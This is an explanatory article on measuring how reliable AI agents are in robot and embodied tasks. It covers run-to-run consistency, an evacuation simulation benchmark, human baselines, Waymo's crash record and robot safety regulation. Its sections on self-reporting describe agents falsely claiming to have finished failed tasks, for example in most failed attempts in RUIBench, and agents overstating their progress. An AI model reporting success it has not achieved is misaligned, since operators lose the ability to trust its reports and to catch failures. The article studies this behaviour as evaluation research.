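Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and customer service, running each task five times. Success rates rose much faster than reliability. Even the newest models often failed tasks they had completed in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when instructions were merely reworded. None of these tasks involved a body or a physical space. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two properties for systems that act on their surroundings: whether they can recover from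 failures and whether people can keep control of them.

### Similar averages on a robot arm

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of two agents with similar averages but different consistency. Both agents are Claude Opus 5, run once in the benchmark's own harness and once in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming agents. They control a simulated two-armed robot by writing short programs, and attempt each of 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks or hanging up a mug, three times from the same starting scene. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the published counts.

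| Agent | Successes in 75 attempts | Tasks never solved | Solved once or twice | Solved all three times | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's harness | 37 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 23 | 2 | 0 | 0.93 |

The two Opus setups differ by only three successes. With the benchmark's harness, Opus solved 19 tasks at least once but only seven every time. With Claude Code, it solved 14 at least once and nine every time. That leaves 12 tasks with mixed results in the first setup and five in the second, a difference that could still be chance with 25 tasks (p ≈ 0.07). Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest consistency of all nine agents tested because it almost always failed.

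### Eleven models in an evacuation alarm

*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (EMRD; La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency in a task where inconsistent answers could be dangerous. A simulated robot enters an unfamiliar building during an evacuation alarm. It has to visit every room to check that nobody is left inside, then name the safest room for people to gather in and explain the choice.

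The 16 buildings are homes, offices, clinics and schools with four to six rooms each. At each step the model gets one image and its position relative to the start. It can turn, move to a visible object, go through a visible doorway, or end the mission. The prompt gives the number of rooms, and the total step budget is ten times that number. An agent that knew the building would need at most 65% of the budget to look in all four directions in every room.

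La Malfa and colleagues tested eight open models and three proprietary ones (Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol) over 5,552 episodes in total. To limit costs, they turned reasoning off for Claude and GPT-6 Sol and set it to low for Gemini, so these three models' scores may understate their abilities. In one version of the test, a program stored the model's map of rooms and objects as notes, and the model saw only the current image and its last three steps. In the other, the model kept its whole history of images but had no notes.

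The open models left at least one room unvisited in 95% of episodes. Some ended the mission early, while others, such as Mistral Small, ran out of steps before visiting every room. Gemini entered 98% of the rooms when it had notes and all of them when it had the full history. The results for Claude and GPT-6 Sol depended heavily on the setup. With notes, each ended the mission early with rooms unvisited in 74% of episodes, compared with 21% for Claude and 10% for GPT-6 Sol with the full history.

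The full history also made some models' final maps less complete. Without notes, the open models' maps contained 29% of the objects they had seen, down from 56%, and Claude's share fell from 77% to 43%. Gemini's share barely changed.

#### Were the choices any good?

The prompt gives four criteria for a gathering room: no hazards, not a corridor, few doorways to cross, and plenty of space. It doesn't rank them, so La Malfa and colleagues count a choice as good unless another room is at least as good on all four and better on at least one. Among the rooms they had entered, open models made a good choice in 75% of episodes with notes, while random picks from the same rooms would have been good in 66%. For proprietary models, the figures were 64% and 49%. The proprietary models entered more rooms, which gave them more ways to choose badly, so their lower score doesn't mean worse judgement.

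Mistral Small scored 72%, below the random policy's 76%. The margin of error is 13 points either way, so this is another below-random score that could easily be noise.

The explanations were less accurate than the choices might suggest. Depending on the model, 23% to 40% of the checkable claims in them contradicted what the agent had seen or the building's layout. Gemini explored and mapped best but had the highest share of false claims.

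#### Does the answer depend on where the robot starts?

Every model started once in each room of each building. The safest room is the same wherever the robot starts, so a reliable agent should usually name the same one. The table shows how often two runs from different starting rooms agreed, and how often they would have agreed by picking at random among the rooms they entered. All figures are percentages from the version with notes. The last two columns come from an experiment with room names, described below.

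| Model | Rooms entered | Same choice from two starts | Random agreement | Switched room, names swapped | Switched room, names unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98 | 62 | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 | 51 | 23 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70 | 49 | 23 | 35 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62 | 46 | 23 | 25 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 53 | 42 | 22 | 30 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 51 | 39 | 21 | 41 | 1 |
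| GLM-4.6V | 55 | 36 | 22 | 41 | 6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 63 | 25 | 23 | 24 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 43 | 17 | 15 | 31 | 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 41 | 11 | 20 | 53 | 22 |

The proprietary models' self-agreement was 54% with notes and 68% with the full history, well above the random rate of 21–22%. The open models averaged 30% and 36%, not significantly above random, but they varied widely. Gemma's 46% was about twice its random rate, while InternVL, Llama and the smallest Qwen model were close to theirs.

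Five of the buildings have two or three equally good rooms, so even an agent that entered every room and broke ties at random would agree with itself only about 83% of the time. GPT-6 Sol came closest, at 73% when it had its full history.

GPT-6 Sol's exploration varied almost as much between runs from the same room as between runs from different rooms. When La Malfa and colleagues repeated one start per building with the same settings, the share of rooms it entered changed by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 16 when it started in a different room. Gemini's share changed by two points in both cases.

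They also asked each model to make its final decision again, giving it the same map, recent steps and image, plus an instruction to finish. The open models repeated their original choice 75% of the time and the proprietary models 77%.

#### Swapping two names

A model could choose the living room because it saw a large space without hazards, or because "living room" sounds safe. To test which, La Malfa and colleagues swapped the names of the chosen room and another room in the final prompt, but kept the objects, doorways and image the same. A model that relied on what it had seen should have chosen the same room under its new name.

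The swap significantly changed the choices of seven of the 11 models, including Claude and GPT-6 Sol. It had no effect on Gemini. The largest effect was on Qwen3-VL 235B, which moved to the room with the old name in 41% of runs, compared with 1% when the names stayed the same.

The swap also changed the names in the model's own recent reasoning, so some models may have been following their earlier conclusion rather than a general belief about living rooms. The models did use the objects, since they mostly kept their choices when every room was called "Other" (65% of the time for open models and 73% for proprietary models, not far below their rates with the original names).

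#### Darkness, smoke and motion noise

Each type of disturbance affected a different part of the task. In near-darkness, about the minimum lighting for an emergency escape route, models still saw most of the objects they saw in normal light, but the share they recorded correctly fell by 28 points for open models and 31 for proprietary ones. In dense smoke, with 2.5 metres of visibility, the share of objects seen fell by 25 points for open models and 39 for proprietary ones.

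Motion noise made the robot's movements and its estimates of its own position inaccurate. This raised the proprietary models' errors in placing objects by 12% to 60%. Gemini had the largest percentage increase, mainly because its error without noise was only 56 centimetres. Open models, whose average error was already about four metres, did not get significantly worse.

None of the disturbances significantly changed how well agents chose among the rooms they entered, but this is weak evidence of robustness. In normal conditions, open models beat random choice by nine points. Dense smoke lowered that margin by nine points on average, enough to eliminate it, but the drop was not statistically significant with 16 buildings. Smoke also kept agents from reaching the safest rooms.

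The buildings contained no people to find and the hazards never spread, so EMRD tests some of the skills an evacuation robot would need, under easier conditions than a real fire. La Malfa and colleagues report no human scores.

### One fire question, asked a hundred times

Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) also used a fire in *Before We Trust Them*, but their evacuation test is only a written multiple-choice question about which of four directions to take. They asked each model the same question 100 times at a temperature of 1.

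With a plain description of the fire, all five models chose the exit every time. When a harder version added that the user's important thesis materials were in the lab, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit only 67 of 100 times. It sent people to the professor's office 32 times, apparently to fetch the documents, and once to a server room that wasn't in the description. At that rate, it would choose the exit five times in a row only about 14% of the time. GPT-5 and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit every time.

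These results measure how stable each model's answer to one question was, not how often it would handle fires correctly, and all the models are from 2025 or earlier. The failure is still serious, because the added sentence gives no reason to walk away from the exit.

The same study includes a real version of the two household robots. Models had to draw a route through a map made of text characters. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved the easy map in all 100 runs and the two harder ones in none. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the three maps in 66, 93 and 73 runs. The newer model was far more capable, but nobody could know in advance whether any one of its runs would succeed.

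Han and colleagues also found that GPT-5 succeeded in 93% of runs on a map with some unknown squares, but its failures included diagonal moves, which the instructions forbade. Moving diagonally and stopping to ask for help count equally as failures in the success rate, although a real robot that cut a corner might hit a wall.

### Does the agent know whether it has finished?

An unreliable robot is easier to work with if it reports its failures. CodeActionBench tests for this by asking the agent to say whether it succeeded each time it ends an attempt. A hidden program then checks the physical result, such as whether a mug is hanging on a rack, and the agent never sees the outcome of that check.

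GPT-6 Astra claimed success 57 times and was right 54 times (95%). Claude Opus 5 was right in 36 of 49 claims with the benchmark's harness and 30 of 41 with Claude Code, 73% in both cases. Gemini 3.6 Flash made 19 false claims of success and succeeded only 15 times in all, so more than half of its success claims were wrong.

The results are different when only failed attempts are counted. Astra correctly reported 14 of its 20 failures, falsely claimed success in three and made no claim in the other three. Opus correctly reported 14 of 38 failures with the benchmark's harness and 12 of 41 with Claude Code. Many of the rest ended without a claim because the agent ran out of steps or time. Across all nine agents, 70% of failed attempts ended without a claim. A missing report is less harmful than a false one because the operator knows that the agent never said it had finished.

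False claims were more common in *RUIBench* (2026), which tests how the design of a robot's software interface affects agents. Agents using Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of their failed attempts, and those using Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, did so in 70.9%. Most did not take another look before making the claim. When a fresh copy of Codex's underlying model judged only the final images that the agent had already received, it recognised 80.9% of the false claims. The agent therefore usually had evidence of failure that its model could interpret, but did not use it.

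Some agents make the opposite mistake and fail to report that they have succeeded. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the open model InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success in only four episodes. EmbodiedEval would have counted all of these as successes in its navigation and object tasks, because its program ends an episode as soon as the conditions are met.

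### Keeping track during a task

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models released in 2026 to judge their progress at every step of 100 tasks in simulated homes. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. Late in a task, all eight models overestimated how much of it they had completed, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average.

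In one attempt, the agent was supposed to eat some bread, but the simulator made it drop the bread. The model concluded from the empty hand that it had eaten, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger reading had not changed. In another, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped a mop and reported with 99% confidence that nothing relevant had changed.

A model's confidence can still be useful if it is lower when the model is wrong. Yang and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct judgement had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this would happen half the time. For judgements of current progress, the figure was 93% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 63% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For judgements of what the last action had changed, it was 83% for Terra and 53% for Gemini.

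Correcting overconfidence doesn't fix this. Yang and colleagues adjusted each model's confidence to match its past accuracy, and Gemini's calibration error on the last type of judgement fell to 0.03%. But the adjusted values were nearly all the same, so they were right on average but didn't help identify which judgements were mistaken.

### Random consistency is not below-random success

La Malfa and colleagues found that open models' choices agreed across runs little more often than random choices did. They measured whether runs agreed with each other, not whether the choices were correct. Runs can agree completely and still all fail. For example, an agent that starts once in each of a building's five rooms could choose the same unsafe room every time, even if another room is clearly the safest.

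| How the agent chooses | Success | Agreement between starts |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest room | 100% | 100% |
| Always the same unsafe room | 0% | 100% |
| A random room | 20% | 20% |
| The room it started in | 20% | 0% |

The second agent scores below random on success because it is consistently wrong. The last agent has the same success rate as random choice but lower agreement. Mistral Small somewhat resembled the last agent in the version with notes. It chose its own starting room in 70% of episodes and its runs agreed 11% of the time, compared with 54% and 20% for random choice. With the full history, its agreement rose to 31%, so the low agreement was specific to the version with notes.

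In Han and colleagues' study, some models scored below random in the usual sense. Models saw a sequence of images from a walk with one image missing, and chose which of two candidates filled the gap. Guessing would be right half the time, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 12% of the time and LLaVA-v1.5-7B 10%. Some models refused to answer or named options that didn't exist, so these scores don't prove that the two models preferred the wrong image.

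Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer can raise its accuracy if it does better than chance, but can lower it if it does worse. For a model that must pick the better of two rooms and whose errors are independent, taking the majority of five answers raises an accuracy of 60% to 68% but lowers an accuracy of 40% to 32%.

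## What should a deployment decision take from these scores?

A score reliably below random supports one narrow decision: nobody should give that model that task, in that setup, without help.

For a deployment decision, the score itself often matters more than how it compares with a random agent's. VILA-40B's zero on EmbodiedEval's navigation tasks may not be worse than chance, but it is low enough to rule the model out, because a delivery robot that arrives at most one time in 20 is unusable. The random score is more useful to a developer, who needs to know whether the model lacks a skill or repeatedly does something that interferes with the task.

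A below-random score isn't enough to judge other models, setups or tasks. Newer models and more helpful harnesses have raised scores in the same household simulators by tens of percentage points, and a model can score above the random agent on one benchmark and below it on another. A company that adds a planner to a weak model therefore has to test the two together.

A low score also does not show that the failures are dangerous, because a model that stops on its first step will score very poorly without breaking anything.

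Beating a random agent is weak evidence that a model is reliable. Random movements of a robot arm almost never complete a task, so a model that succeeded 1% of the time would easily beat them. GPT-4o comfortably beat the random agent in EmbodiedEval but still failed three quarters of the tasks.

### Two robots that each succeed 90% of the time

In an invented example, two robots fetch things for the residents of a care home, and each completes 90% of requests. When the first robot fails, it stands still and a member of staff fetches the item. When the second fails, it drops the item on the resident. A random agent controlling the same kind of robot completes 5% of requests, and a person using the same controls completes 97%. Both robots get the same normalised score:

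100 × (90 − 5) / (97 − 5) ≈ 92

To tell them apart, the care home has to put a price on failures. Say that a completed request saves €2 of staff time, standing still costs nothing, and a dropped item costs €50 on average in injuries and damage. Then

value per request = €2 × success rate − €50 × drop rate

| Agent | Completes the request | Drops the item on someone | Value per request |
|---|---|---|---|
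| First robot | 90% | 0% | €1.80 |
| Second robot | 90% | 10% | −€3.20 |
| Random agent | 5% | 1% | −€0.40 |
| Person at the controls | 97% | 0.1% | €1.89 |
| No robot | 0% | 0% | €0 |

The second robot is the worst option in the table, well below the random agent, even though it completes 18 times as many requests. A more capable robot gets into more situations where it can do harm, whereas the random agent rarely picks up anything it could drop.

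Matching the human success rate would not fix this. A robot that completed 97% of requests but dropped the item in every failure would hit residents 30 times as often as the person does.

The second robot would be worth having only if it dropped items in fewer than 3.6% of requests (1.80/50). If the harm were a serious injury priced at €1 million, the limit would fall to about one in 556,000 requests. The prices are the weakest part of the calculation, because with them thousands of small conveniences can outweigh a broken hip, and the person with the broken hip isn't the one whose time the robot saved. A care home could instead set a ceiling on serious injuries and compare the value of only those robots that stay below it.

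EmbodiedEval could not distinguish these two robots. Cheng and colleagues list seven kinds of condition their program can check, such as where the agent is, what it has picked up and which answer it chose. None of them records breakage or injury. The waypoints are all on clear ground with no obstacles between them, so the agent can't walk into anyone. To hand something over, it only has to hold the object and stand next to the person. These simplifications are sensible in a test of general ability, and the paper warns against relying too much on multimodal language models for decisions in critical situations.

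### When doing nothing is the right baseline

The care home is choosing between a robot and no robot, so its baseline is staff fetching the item themselves, which has a value of €0. Of the two robots, only the first has a higher value.

The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on a model. In de Curtò and colleagues' driving simulator, a model that crashed half as often as the random policy would look like a clear improvement, but would still crash more than 12 times as often as a policy of always slowing down. Because a car that always slows down is of little use as transport, testers need to report how much an agent gets done as well as how much harm it does.

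Doing nothing can also be harmful. A robot that stands still during an evacuation leaves rooms unchecked, and a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash. Some robots on legs or wheels need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable if they lose power. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers these machines. Cutting power to a two-legged robot next to a frail resident could be worse than letting it finish its task, so its maker has to design a safe way to stop and test that stop like any other skill.

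### Who were the people?

A human reference score depends on who took part and under what conditions. EmbodiedEval's human participants were new to the tasks, but Cheng and colleagues do not state how many people took part, how they recruited them or how much practice they allowed. If one person did all 328 tasks, most of the score would come from someone with hours of experience with the controls, whereas if 30 people did about 11 tasks each, it would come from beginners.

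Other human scores in this field come from two of a paper's authors, a single tester, or the people who built the environment, so they are a poor guide to how well people in general would do.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists what developers should publish about a human baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why a comparison would not be appropriate or feasible. These requirements would also suit embodied tests, where developers should add how long people practised with the controls and how much their scores varied.

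Even a robot that matches the human scores in these studies may be far worse than the care worker it would replace. The people tested looked at a simulator on a screen and chose from a restricted set of actions, often the same awkward ones the model had. A care worker can use both hands, hear a resident cry out and feel a cup slipping.

### Comparing driverless cars with drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis have produced a much stronger kind of evidence, because the comparison with human drivers measures harm on real roads. However, the taxis run on a specialised driving system, so their record doesn't show how well a general multimodal model would drive.

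*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, compared about 50 million driverless miles with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. The hard part was counting crashes the same way for both. Until 2025, companies had to report even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, but people never report about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These made up 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads in the companies' reports.

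By that count, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, but the definition of a crash matters far more. Waymo's rate was 1.3 crashes per million miles, which implies a human rate of about 4. If 22% of the reports for Waymo's driverless cars also counted as crashes, including every report would have raised their rate to about 5.8, 45% higher than the human rate.

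The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

Even a fair human average is a modest standard. The institute's president, David Harkey, points out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive, so a car that only matched the average would be matching a figure that includes drunk drivers. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than humans is better than nothing but still not good enough. That is a fair objection to making the human rate the final target, but the comparison with human drivers is still the relevant one for a passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and an ordinary one.

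### 270 million miles and a closed freeway

Waymo's own figures cover more driving. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. It also found 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on ordinary streets.

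The ban and the mileage record are consistent, because a car can have an excellent average and still fail repeatedly in one unusual situation. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of crashes. Freeway trips for passengers in California had also begun only a year earlier, and construction closures make up a small part of any trip.

This one had happened before. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes an earlier suspension, when Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed freeway construction zones. Waymo made corrections and began restoring freeway rides in late July, but the regulator said its cars continued to enter active construction zones. Waymo evidently found it much harder to confirm that the repair worked than to find the fault on the road.

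Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so miles from earlier versions may not describe today's cars. Likewise, a robot's earlier scores may not describe it after its developer replaces the language model or rewrites the prompt. Reimer also points out that remote staff can step in when a car has trouble. Waymo's record therefore depends on both the cars and the staff, and a company that copied the software without the staff could not rely on that record.

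### Are simulated tests still worth running?

Waymo's evidence took years to collect, and its cars shared the road with others throughout. Simulated tests are cheap and hurt nobody, but they may predict real performance poorly. For example, most household simulators do the gripping for the agent. In EmbodiedLab, where models had to operate a robot arm themselves, most failures came from handling the equipment.

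People who defend simulated tests usually argue that the tests only have to screen out bad systems. A model that can't find the kitchen when every path is clear and the floor is never slippery is unlikely to do better in a physical robot.

Suppose a company has 100 candidate robots, of which ten are good enough for the job. A simulated test passes nine of the ten good ones and 18 of the 90 bad ones. The company then needs only 27 real trials instead of 100. But two thirds of the robots that passed are bad, and the test rejected one good robot, perhaps because the harness suited it badly. If the simulation passed good and bad robots at the same rate, it would reduce the number of trials only by discarding robots at random.

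EmbodiedEval includes no comparison with real robots, so nobody can say how many good and bad systems would pass it. Screening out systems with very low scores is still reasonable if somebody has checked the evaluation harness, but that reasoning doesn't support approving a robot because it passed.

### Evidence that a benchmark can't supply

A robot that passes needs trials in the place where it will work, because some problems may only appear there, such as getting wedged in a doorway, as Zhou and colleagues' robot did. A care home has its own hazards, such as walking frames, dim corridors at night and residents who grab the robot's arm. A good record in one building may not hold in the next, just as Waymo's results differed between Phoenix and San Francisco.

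Rare, severe failures are harder to test for. If a robot causes no serious injury in *n* independent attempts, its true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Attempting all 328 EmbodiedEval tasks without causing an injury would rule out only rates above 0.9%. To show that a robot stays below one injury in 556,000 requests, the care home would need about 1.7 million requests without an injury. Even 270 million miles without a particular kind of accident would not rule out a rate of one every 90 million miles.

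Nobody will run 1.7 million trials before buying a robot, so its designers also have to limit how much damage a failure can do. For example, they can make the arm slow and light and prevent the robot from carrying boiling water. Testers can also set up dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur.

A robot must also be able to stop and hand over to a person, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't notice that it has failed. Agents in CodeActionBench often ended a failed attempt without reporting the failure, so a robot's own reports are not enough. Human supervision also has weaknesses. IIHS notes that monitoring a partly automated car is so monotonous that drivers' attention fades, and that many drivers trust the system too much. A realistic trial would measure how long a busy care worker takes to notice a problem and stop the robot.

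After release, someone has to keep recording ordinary use as well as accidents. US rules require companies to report driverless car crashes but not the miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The institute's researchers also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from another company, Cruise, but without the mileage they could not tell whether that number was high or low. An operator of household robots would need to log the number of requests, the near misses and the software version in use at the time.

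### What robot safety standards cover

Robot standards deal mainly with hazards, such as physical contact with people, and several are still in draft. The current standard for industrial robots, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, excludes household products and service robots in places open to the public (Standards New Zealand), though its safety principles can still be useful for robots outside its scope (ANSI).

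A care-home robot would more naturally come under ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which covers personal and commercial use, including physical contact with people. In June 2026 the new edition, meant to replace the one from 2014, was a final draft awaiting approval. The separate standard for self-balancing robots was at an earlier stage, and it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years. A two-legged robot in a care home could lose its balance and would have untrained users. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, that existing standards overlook both the risk of robots losing their balance and the behaviour of untrained users.

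The European Union's Machinery Regulation deals more directly with learned models. According to IBF Solutions, it will apply from 20 January 2027, following a correction to the original text. An independent body must assess machinery in which machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function (European Parliament, *Regulation on machinery products*, 2023).

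Both parts of that condition leave gaps. If a language model decides what the care-home robot fetches and a conventional sensor stops the arm on contact, the model may not count as performing a safety function, even though it could have the robot carry something heavy over a resident's head. The manufacturer would still have to meet the general requirements, but this rule would not require it to use an independent assessor. The testing company Intertek also points out in *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* that the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the rule covers models that learn only before release, as most models in use do, or only models that keep learning afterwards.

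Some of the general requirements in the text published by the Council of the EU (2023) cover things that EmbodiedEval's success rate does not measure. A machine that works unsupervised must give a sound or light signal if a fault could endanger people. Its instructions must describe the remaining risks and what to do in a breakdown, and must allow for misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee.

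Much like the care-home calculation, the Regulation requires the Commission to combine the probability of harm with its severity when deciding which kinds of machinery need independent assessment. The Commission also looks at serious "close calls" as well as accidents, so three cars in a construction closure would count even though nobody was hurt.

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that an EU law published on 24 July 2026 moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now write more specific health and safety requirements for that AI, and could use them to settle whether a model that stopped learning before release needs an independent assessment.
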